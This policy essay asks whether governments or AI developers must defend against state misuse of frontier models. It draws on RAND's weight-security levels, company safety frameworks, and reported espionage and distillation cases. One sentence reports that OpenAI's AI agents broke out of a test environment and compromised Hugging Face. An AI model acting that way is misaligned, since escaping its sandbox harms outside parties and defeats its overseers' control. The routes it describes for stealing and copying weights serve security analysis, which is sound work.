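# Are state-level AI misuse threats the responsibility of governments or of developers?

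## How states could misuse AI models, and what developers promise to stop

State misuse of AI means that a government, or people whom a government runs, funds or directs, use an AI model to do harm, such as breaking into another country's ministries or speeding up work on a weapon. The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable of their time. A small number of companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These developers publish rules on which dangers they guard against, written mainly with criminals, terrorists and lone users in mind. The rules often leave out targeted operations by hostile states. A common justification is that defence against a foreign state is a government's job.

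### What developers have to protect

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model's output becomes useful. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a US policy research organisation on protecting weights from theft, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). Someone who steals the weights therefore gets the model without paying to train it. The thief still needs some computers and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its calculations, but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

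Most customers never handle the model file. They type into a chat window or connect their own software to the developer's programming interface, and the developer runs the model on machines it controls. A model that outsiders can use this way is called a deployed model. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can refuse it, record it or close the account that sent it.

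Developers use several kinds of safeguard. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers are separate programs that monitor traffic and block dangerous exchanges, including ones the model would have answered. Account checks screen users by country, payment card and institution. Information security protects the model's weights. The other safeguards depend on it, because a thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks and can train the refusals away.

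Anthropic's biological classifier has the narrow purpose of keeping novices from learning how to make known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's report on people it caught misusing its Claude models. Two researchers used Claude for toxin work that was part of state-supported research programmes, and the classifier let most of it through, as Anthropic had intended. The work looked largely therapeutic, and a request from someone designing a painkiller can be the same as one from someone designing a poison. Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026 for evading its rules on which regions it serves. The company concluded that it can safely offer advanced biological help only to users it has vetted.

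Developers publish their promises to stop misuse in frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they watch for and the safeguards those capabilities trigger. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, dates the first frameworks to September 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. Four more joined later, and METR counted twelve companies that had published theirs. The frameworks are mostly voluntary in origin and change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, including four from February to May 2026.

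RAND notes that these frameworks sort models into levels of risk and often define a level by the attackers the developer should secure the model against. A framework of that kind commits the developer to stopping only the attackers it lists.

### The routes open to a state

The most familiar route is to hack the developer and copy the model's weights. Intelligence services already use the same techniques on other companies. In Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in 2010 and traced to China, the attackers used targeted phishing to get at the trade secrets of Google and other leading US companies. They were not after AI models, which hardly existed in today's form. Public cases are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

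A state can also steal model weights through an employee, either by recruiting someone already inside or by getting its own person hired. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*). Ding had taken hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology to build a startup in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Stealing weights would mean moving terabytes of data, but the thief would hold the same position of trust. States have their largest advantage over other attackers in planting employees. RAND's experts put the chance that a crime syndicate could do it at an ordinary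 technology company at 20% or less, and the chance for a top-priority operation by a leading state at more than 80%.

States can also simply use the product, under a false name if necessary. This kind of misuse has the most public evidence because the developer can see its own traffic. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 targets in September 2025. The company's 2026 report describes a spying operation, which Anthropic links to Russia, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators used AI agents to monitor whether security products were detecting their malware and to rebuild it whenever they were.

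The same report describes a clear case of a front account. Someone opened it with a randomly generated email address and ran it through US infrastructure that hid its origin. A reseller used the account as a relay to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them spent about an hour having Claude draft a grant application for a state-associated laboratory to study the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The application described work on weakening such a virus, and it is unclear what that work might have led to. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have contributed to weapons as well as medicines.

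Distillation copies a model without needing its weights. The copier asks the deployed model many questions and trains another model on the answers, but the original's safeguards do not carry over. The technique is normal when the owner agrees. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba did it without permission between May and July 2026, through thousands of fraudulent accounts and more than 151 million exchanges, and used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters reported Anthropic's findings about Chinese firms as accusations, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. Alibaba is a company, so the case is evidence of copying but does not show what any government does with the copy. Distillation is a security matter because Anthropic found, in its own experiments, that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities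 even when the collected answers contain little on those subjects.

The last route is to download the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download, including a weapons laboratory. A leak has the same effect. After Meta's language model spread across the internet in 2023, Meta could not recall any of the copies. RAND concludes that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, so the developer has to weigh the danger before publishing it.

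These routes call for different defences. Information security protects against hackers and insiders, but not against a customer using a false name. Classifiers and account checks can catch that customer, or someone distilling the model, but they can't stop someone who steals it. Very few defences remain once an open-weight model is released. Someone who says that "defence against states" belongs to governments could therefore mean any of several different jobs.

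### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most of the later debate about theft of model weights uses RAND's terms. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government national security staff and 14 senior people at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to obtain model weights and asked how likely each was to work for attackers of different strength. They sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5.

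| Attacker class | Typical attackers | Rough resources for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies; also disgruntled employees, who have less money but inside access | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
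| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state help such as legal cover | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5 |

States are the main attackers in the top two classes, OC4 and OC5. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible for these classes but not for the three below them, so a developer needs to defend against those eight to reach SL4 but not SL3. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that they care about most. An argument for leaving OC5 to governments therefore does not automatically apply to OC4.

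The levels are cumulative. At SL2, a developer keeps the weights on servers, never on laptops, and carries out ordinary security practices well. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, tight limits on who can access the weights, and two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four such layers and a security team of about 100 people. It also requires hardware that limits the data leaving the place where the weights are stored to about 5% of the weights' size per year, so a thief who captured every outgoing byte would need about 20 years to collect the full file.

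SL5 calls for eight layers of security, armed guards, and weights kept either on a network with no outside connection or inside tamper-proof devices that can run the model but not release the weights. RAND knew of no such device. RAND also states SL5's goal more cautiously than those of the lower levels. SL4 describes a system that can "likely" thwart most standard operations by leading state attackers, while SL5 describes one that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of their top-priority operations.

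RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. In its list of measures, RAND suggests that this community could give developers a short list of trusted hardware suppliers. Software would have to come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. National security agencies would advise on making devices tamper-proof, and government bodies would supply the full specifications for protection equal to that of top secret intelligence. Senior staff would get counterintelligence support. RAND did not think that a government had to accredit the result, and its study did not cover what governments themselves should do.

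The experts disagreed about the top of this scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's judgement that the job needs government help falls between these views. RAND researchers later reached a similar judgement in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same five classes to the theft of research know-how. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because people carry it in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* found that the top two levels might need support from the national security community. It advised developers who expect to need SL5 to start talking to that community as early as possible, because vetting staff and hardening buildings take years.

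RAND's scale measures protection against theft and mimicry of the weights but excludes abuse of legitimate access, so a developer could reach SL5 and still serve a weapons laboratory through a reseller. Its attacker classes also rest on headcounts and budgets from 2024, and AI is changing what a small team can do. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a hacktivist, several financially motivated individuals and a state espionage operator had each kept up campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Its investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. This makes it harder to apply any rule that covers criminals but not states, because whoever applies it has to tell them apart.

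A developer makes an exclusion when it decides that its safeguards need not stop a given attacker. If it justifies this by saying that a government deals with that attacker instead, it also claims a handoff. That claim raises the questions of whose job it is to stop a state from stealing or misusing a frontier model, and whether anyone is doing that job on each route a state could take.

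## The reasons developers give for leaving state programmes out

A developer can give three reasons for leaving state programmes out of its safeguards. It can say that a state could do about as much harm without its model, that states are dangerous but a single company can't stop them, or that stopping them is a government's job.

Developers often give these reasons together, but they have different consequences. If a model gives states no uplift, nobody has to do anything. If one company can't stop a state, the danger remains unless someone else deals with it. Only the claim that defence is a government's job passes responsibility to someone else, and that works only if some government has accepted it.

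In 2025, Anthropic's reason for leaving state programmes out was that its models would give them no uplift. In 2026, it said instead that it could not act alone. It has come close to calling defence a government's job, but has never quite said so.

### Anthropic in 2025: states gain too little to matter

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's frontier safety framework, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level had a deployment standard against misuse by customers and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

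Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covered threats from hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that target many organisations without singling Anthropic out. It left out state programmes that specifically target the company, for instance through a new method of attack or a compromised employee. It also left out about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, which can build new attacks from zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker). Anthropic said it excluded these attackers because further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

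Anthropic attached a test to this claim. Before relying on ASL-3, it had to check that the model fell well short of the next set of capability thresholds. A model would cross one of these, which Anthropic added in March 2025, if it could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. Anthropic defined this as letting a team with the skills of entry-level biology PhDs come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. It expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards, and described ASL-4 security as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Models that could dramatically speed up AI research would need at least the same security.

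In 2025 Anthropic intended to defend against states itself once its models became useful enough to them, so it was not saying that the job belonged to someone else.

The plan had two weaknesses. Anthropic had not yet worked out what ASL-4 involved and promised the details in a later update. It also listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and said it would run tests, but it did not set a level of hacking ability that would require stronger safeguards. A model could therefore be very useful to a state's hackers without crossing any threshold.

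In May 2025, version 2.2 also widened the exclusion for insiders. Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded every state-compromised insider and any sophisticated insider, which it defined as someone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog. For weapons that novices could build, it mainly feared that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. The other trigger for ASL-3 security was AI that could do the work of a junior researcher. Anthropic's worry there was sabotage by the AI itself,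 which doesn't require theft.

This is a reasonable argument about which risk is bigger, but theft by a state could still be harmful. A state that stole the weights could publish them or lose control of them, and then novices everywhere would have the unguarded model that Anthropic feared. States also have their greatest advantage over criminals in using insiders, according to the experts RAND interviewed.

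Anthropic planned defences that also hinder the state attackers it left out of scope. The ASL-3 plans it published in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026) included fake model weights as bait for intruders, a requirement that more than one person approve access to the real weights, and security staff with experience against advanced persistent threats (patient, well-resourced hacking groups, many of them state-run). The exclusion meant only that Anthropic did not have to show that these defences would be enough against such attackers.

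### Anthropic in 2026: one company cannot do it alone

When Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, it said it had always expected some of the later safeguards, such as making its models highly robust against misuse by state-level actors, to be "difficult or impossible" to achieve on its own (Anthropic, 2026). It had hoped that by the time its models were capable enough to need these safeguards, the danger would be obvious and it could work with governments around the world. But it said that governments had acted slowly on AI safety and that the policy climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

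The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts defence against states in the second category. The table shows how version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, treats the three capabilities most relevant here.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans on its own | What it recommends for the whole industry |
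|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for more kinds of use, plus policy recommendations for policymakers | A strong argument that covers well-resourced attackers, probably with security around RAND's SL4 |
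| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, for example on weapons or AI | Experimental security projects, close monitoring of its internal AI work and an outside review of its risk reports | A strong argument that covers users backed by top-tier states and insiders with full access, probably with security around SL4 |

Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the right-hand column. But it promises that if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it promises to match or exceed those measures.

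The wording of the threshold for new weapons has also changed. The 2025 version named state programmes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example. Since May 2026 the test has been whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic said that this more closely tracked the threat it cared about. A state laboratory easily fits the description, but the threshold no longer uses the word "state".

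Anthropic says it can't defend against state programmes alone, partly for engineering reasons. To illustrate the scale of the problem, its announcement quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 security was not yet possible. But Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry and declines to promise it, and RAND did not call SL4 impossible. The quotation therefore supports a much narrower exclusion than the one Anthropic makes.

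The second meaning is about competition, and it is the more important of the two. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to build strong safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. On this view, Anthropic may be able to reach SL4 but be unwilling to do so while its rivals don't. The competition problem also needs a different remedy. A law requiring every frontier developer to reach SL4 would solve it without any intelligence agency guarding a company's servers, at least for the developers within the law's reach.

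In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count the change as a weakening of Anthropic's future security commitments, because protection against state-level theft now appears only among the recommendations. They also point out that Anthropic has not lowered any existing protection, and that the old policy already let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a similar point about the old commitments in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that nobody would keep. But they think that if the real problem is collective, Anthropic should, by its own logic, be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

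In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, Anthropic aims to achieve a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. The roadmap also includes "moonshot" projects to explore security against the world's best-resourced attackers. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, with no outside connection, were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not put the same effort into physical security. A second prototype checks that the outputs the company serves come from a particular set of model weights.

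The work also shows that the limits on what a company can do can change. Anthropic's view of what was practical changed within five months, so the capacity argument needs regular checking.

### Where the government's job is only implied

Anthropic's reasoning so far does not include a claim that a government is dealing with the attackers it leaves out. In the announcement, Anthropic describes governments as partners it hoped to coordinate with, but complains that their cooperation was slow to come. That complaint counts against reading the announcement as a handoff to governments.

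Anthropic's policy comes closest to a handoff to governments in its plan for new chemical and biological weapons. Once a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, write recommendations for early detection and response, and share them with policymakers. Somebody outside the company would then have to carry out the detection and response. The policy doesn't name a government body for this or describe what happens if none takes it up.

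OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High when it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI describes the danger as terrorism by "non-state actors", but the definition gives no reason for leaving out state programmes.

But one of the framework's general rules works rather like the no-uplift reason. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the attacker could not already cause the harm at the same scale and cost with the tools available around 2021. A country that already had a working bioweapons programme would often fall outside this rule, but it would fall inside if it could suddenly do the same work for a tenth of the money.

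OpenAI's Critical levels cover state as well as non-state attackers. A model reaches Critical in biology if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or production process itself with the right equipment. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI's account of the harm includes attacks on military systems. In both fields, OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On paper, OpenAI kept responsibility for the most dangerous capabilities.

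OpenAI gives government the clearest role on nuclear and radiological weapons. If a model could help someone develop a nuclear threat without detection, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with "appropriate US government actors", partly because the relevant information is classified. OpenAI would still apply the safeguards itself.

The framework may change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach, and published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's own AI agents had broken out of their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

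Three OpenAI policy papers give governments the job of setting rules, testing models and preparing the country, and leave developers the job of securing their own systems. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists "increasingly sophisticated state-backed cyber activity" among the signs that threats are accelerating. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) asks the United States to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and to prepare a government-wide plan for the national security problems that frontier AI creates. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

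In August 2026 a wider group of more than 100 organisations called on both governments and industry to prepare for AI-powered attacks, which suggests they think the two should share responsibility.

### How other developers draw the line

The other large developers mostly set their limits by naming the attackers they defend against or the people they worry a model could help. In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, aimed for security good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its model. In its own 2025 framework, Microsoft promised to protect models it rated high-risk against most cybercrime groups and insiders, and said that securing the next category, critical-risk models, needed further work. Amazon defined its weapons threshold by the help a model gives to non-experts and its hacking threshold by the help it gives to moderately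 skilled attackers, and neither group includes state programmes.

In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL2 on RAND's scale for models that could give substantial help with a mass-casualty chemical or biological attack, and roughly SL4 for models that could automate the work of its AI researchers. It therefore accepted that some models need protection against states. But like Anthropic a year later, it presented these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's security does little for society if a thief can take an equivalent model from a rival.

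Unlike the other developers, Meta says it considers state actors. This could lead to real restrictions on models that run only on Meta's own computers, but it can't make much difference for an open-weight model once Meta has published the weights.

Of these companies, only Anthropic has explicitly justified leaving out a named group of state attackers on the grounds that they would gain no uplift. That reason can be tested against later events.

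### Does the no-uplift reason still hold?

Anthropic's 2025 exclusion covered groups that could build new attacks from zero-days, on the assumption that a model would add little to what they could already do. In hacking, that assumption has held up badly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had put a model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, a skill that used to set the best attackers apart.

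The UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, tested this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Zero Energy was hardened, and its builders had not planted a way in. Both versions of Astra did original security research and took over the network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Only in April had a model first beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network.

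The conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. A foreign ministry with an alert security team would be a harder target. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is a much better guide to what a state could do with stolen weights, the case Anthropic excluded. It doesn't show what a state could do through an ordinary account.

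The test measured what the models can do but not uplift, because it didn't compare state hackers using Astra with state hackers working without it. Someone who thinks the models give states no uplift can still argue that the leading cyber powers already employ people who can break into a network like this one, so the model only saves them wages.

But skilled labour is one of the main limits on how much spying a state can do. If a model can do a good part of the work of the 100-person state operation RAND describes for a few hundred dollars a run, the same agency can go after many more targets. Most states are not leading cyber powers, and a middling intelligence service that could never hire enough people to find zero-days gains far more from such a model than the best services do. Anthropic's own threshold for state weapons programmes applied to "moderately resourced" ones.

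States' use of AI also suggests that it helps them. The Chinese group and the Russia-linked operation that Anthropic caught spying with Claude both sent their work through an American company that could read it and shut them down. An intelligence service has little reason to take that risk if the model adds nothing. Anthropic also judged that a state espionage operator had managed without the skilled team such a campaign used to need. This is direct evidence that a model added to a state's capabilities, though it comes from the company's own investigations and covers only the operators it caught.

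Anthropic might reply that stealing a ministry's emails is not a catastrophe, and its current policy does cover only catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 had dropped its references to cyber operations without explanation, and suggested that Anthropic may now think them unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. That would be a coherent position, but it changes the reason for the exclusion from the 2025 policy's claim that a state's ability to do harm would not meaningfully increase to a claim that the extra harm is too small to count as a catastrophe.

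The argument that models give states no uplift is stronger for biological weapons. The ASL-3 threshold concerns novices making known weapons, and a state with trained microbiologists and proper laboratories has the least to gain from that kind of help. The test results are also hard to interpret. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial it had supported to find out gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

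New kinds of weapon are different, because even a well-funded programme may lack the few people who know how to do the work. In the part of its roadmap dated February 2026, Anthropic treated models that could help with this work as a possible advance "in the next few months". It also thought its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, in fields including weapons development, as soon as early 2027. Such a model would be useful to almost any state, and Anthropic recommends protecting it even against users backed by the most powerful states.

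## The argument that defence against states is a government's job

If a model helps a state's hackers or weapons scientists, its developer can no longer leave them out of its safeguards on the ground that they gain nothing. But it could still argue that defence against states is a government's job. It could admit that a foreign intelligence service would gain a great deal from its model and say that stopping the service is someone else's work. No developer has published this argument in full, but a careful defender would put it in four premises:

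1. Protecting people from hostile states is a core duty of government, which alone has intelligence services, counterintelligence, diplomacy and armed force.
2. A developer cannot stop a determined state by its own means.
3. Nobody has to prevent what they cannot prevent, when someone else is able and obliged to prevent it.
4. A government has taken up the defence.

The conclusion is that developers may leave state programmes out of what their safeguards must stop.

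Companies made this argument long before frontier AI. *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies* (Carr, 2016) quotes a witness at a 2005 US congressional hearing on the control systems that run privately owned infrastructure, such as power and water supply. He said industry saw stopping "the larger threats" as the government's job, and he named organised crime, terrorists and nation states. The infrastructure companies expected to deal with lone hackers and possibly with politically motivated ones. AI developers ask for a much smaller exemption, because their frameworks mostly do cover criminals and terrorists. Since the two industries draw the line between company and government responsibility in such different places, that line can't follow simply from what governments are for.

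### Whether a government's duty releases anyone else

Few people dispute that governments owe their citizens protection from foreign attack. Carr quotes two scholars, Myriam Dunn Cavelty and Manuel Suter, who call it "a core task of the state" and think a government should be very careful about passing it to companies. Governments also have tools that companies lack, such as recruiting an informant inside a foreign intelligence service, expelling its officers, imposing sanctions or using force. It would be dangerous to let a company try any of this. If a developer broke into a foreign agency's computers in revenge, perhaps choosing the wrong agency, its whole country would face the consequences. Voters can also remove a government that defends them badly, but they have no say over a developer's board.

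These points show that governments have a duty, but they don't rule out a duty for developers, because two parties can owe people the same protection. For example, when a school takes children on a coach trip, both the school and the driver have to keep them safe.

The case for leaving defence to governments also depends on the type of defence. Carnegie Endowment (2018) studied the measures companies might use to defend themselves online, which range from firewalls and encryption to retaliatory attacks on the attacker's network. The case is strong for retaliation and weak for firewalls, and developers' safeguards are much more like firewalls. A developer needs no spies or soldiers to refuse a request, close an account or limit who can copy the weights. Only the developer can do these jobs, since no intelligence agency sits between a customer and the model.

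Private defence against foreign states isn't new either. Carr recounts that most of the ships in the English fleet that defeated the Spanish Armada were privately owned. They sailed under contract to the Admiralty, so a defender of the argument could reply that the government should hire and direct private owners in this way. In modern cyber security, the division of responsibility is less clear. Eichensehr's law review article *Public-Private Cybersecurity* counts defending private networks against state-sponsored attackers among the functions in which both the US government and companies have a role. SecurityWeek's *Government Can't Win the Cyber War Without the Private Sector* points out that private companies built the infrastructure governments want to secure, which limits what a state can secure on its own.

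A better reply in defence of the argument is that vaguely shared responsibility fails. Carr interviewed officials and company staff in both countries over 18 months. Successive US presidents had called the partnership with business the cornerstone of cyber security, yet none had defined who was to do what. Carr describes the result as disputed responsibility. A clear division would be better, but both sides have to agree to it. Research she draws on suggests that partnerships are more likely to work when the partners set out clear lines of responsibility at the start. A developer that announces on its own that states are out of scope has told the government what it won't do, but the two have not agreed who is responsible for what.

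Dividing the work by type of attacker is also hard when nobody can be sure who is attacking. Carr points out that attackers online can often hide where they come from, yet national strategies list criminals, terrorists and hostile states as if they were easy to tell apart. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, security specialists mostly suspected an insider, while the US government blamed North Korea. If the duty to defend Sony had depended on who the attacker was, nobody would have known whose job it was during the attack. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, adds that the state and non-state worlds share models, staff, cloud services and open-source tools.

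A defender of this argument could avoid the problem by setting the limit according to attackers' resources. A developer could say, for example, that it does not design against a thousand people with a billion dollars, whoever they are. That rule is workable, but it no longer matches the claim that defence against states is a government's job. The developer would be responsible for stopping a poor state's hackers, and the government might be responsible for stopping a very rich criminal group.

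It is easier to divide the work by task, as Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology do in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026). They argue that responding to cyberattacks and recovering from them has traditionally been the government's job and should remain so. They also want government to keep collecting and sharing warnings from companies and intelligence agencies. But they hold AI companies responsible for part of cyber defence too, especially because of the threats the companies' own technology creates. This is probably the most careful published case for a government role, and it gives developers no grounds to ignore a class of attacker.

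Developers who fully accept that defence against states is a government's job may not like the consequences. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat the security of frontier laboratories as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". If they are right, a company is not free to decide that states are out of scope, or even how many guards to hire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants much firmer commitments from developers, but in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he accepts the worry that a government with an arbitrary veto over model releases could use it as leverage over a company for any purpose.

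### How much a developer can do against a state

In 2017 Jeanette Manfra, a senior cyber security official at the US Department of Homeland Security, conceded that "a company can't single-handedly defend itself from a nation state attacker", according to the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts go further and think commercial products and ordinary good practice cannot currently protect any internet-connected system from a state.

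Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, disagrees that defence against states is a government's job, but his *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* sets out the reasons for that view fairly. He notes that an attacker has many ways in and needs only one to work. A state can also spend heavily on an attack, as with Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and reportedly cost around a billion dollars. A developer's own staff may be spies, or a foreign government may be threatening them. Some standard remedies would ruin the company. For example, American developers can't require a security clearance of everyone, because so many of their key people are not American citizens.

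But two of the defeats Brundage mentions were defeats of governments. Iran lost at Natanz despite taking very serious steps to protect it, and Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. If losing to a top state proves that a defender cannot defend, then governments cannot either, and premise 3 excuses the developer only when someone else can. Manfra began her sentence by admitting the same about the government, saying "We cannot secure the homeland alone".

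Governments don't need to stop every attack. They make attacks harder and more expensive, and they can punish some of them afterwards. That is a sensible standard, but developers can also make attacks harder and more expensive.

Brundage proposes protecting the weights of the few most capable models, rather than trying to keep every research idea secret. The aim is to make stealing the weights cost much more than recreating them. The weights take up terabytes, and hardly anyone needs direct access to them, including most researchers at the company that made them. Engineers can therefore limit how fast data leaves the building, as RAND's SL4 requires, and let out only certain kinds of traffic, while customers continue to use the model. Brundage compares the weights to the private keys that underpin secure websites. Some of those keys would be worth billions to a thief, yet their owners routinely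 keep them safe while billions of people depend on them every day.

Even a partly successful defence would matter, because states have limited budgets and competing priorities. RAND estimates that even the leading cyber powers can mount only a handful of top-priority operations, so a developer that can stop ordinary ones forces a foreign service to use one of that handful for the theft. Most states can't mount any. Banning customer accounts used for misuse also helps, because although a state can always open another, it loses time and reveals something of its methods to investigators.

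The first of two serious replies is that an attacker blocked by one company moves on to another. *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider* (Rosenzweig 2013) describes this as a diversion effect, in which one company's firewall sends the attacker to a neighbour with a worse one. If a rival has a model nearly as good, the state steals that instead. Brundage himself thought, when he wrote, that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, and Ji and Lohn expect others to catch up with any powerful hacking model soon. On those assumptions, good security at one developer leaves the state with a slightly worse model for some months. How useful that is depends on what defenders do with the time. A few months may be enough to repair a good deal of software, but they do little against a ten-year weapons programme.

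The other reply is that security is too expensive for developers, mostly because it slows their work. If fewer employees can reach the weights, fewer can contribute, and researchers who find the rules unbearable can join a competitor. Brundage thinks a company would rule out a measure that slowed its research by half. But in this reply, "cannot" means that a developer could adopt such a measure but won't accept the slowdown on its own.

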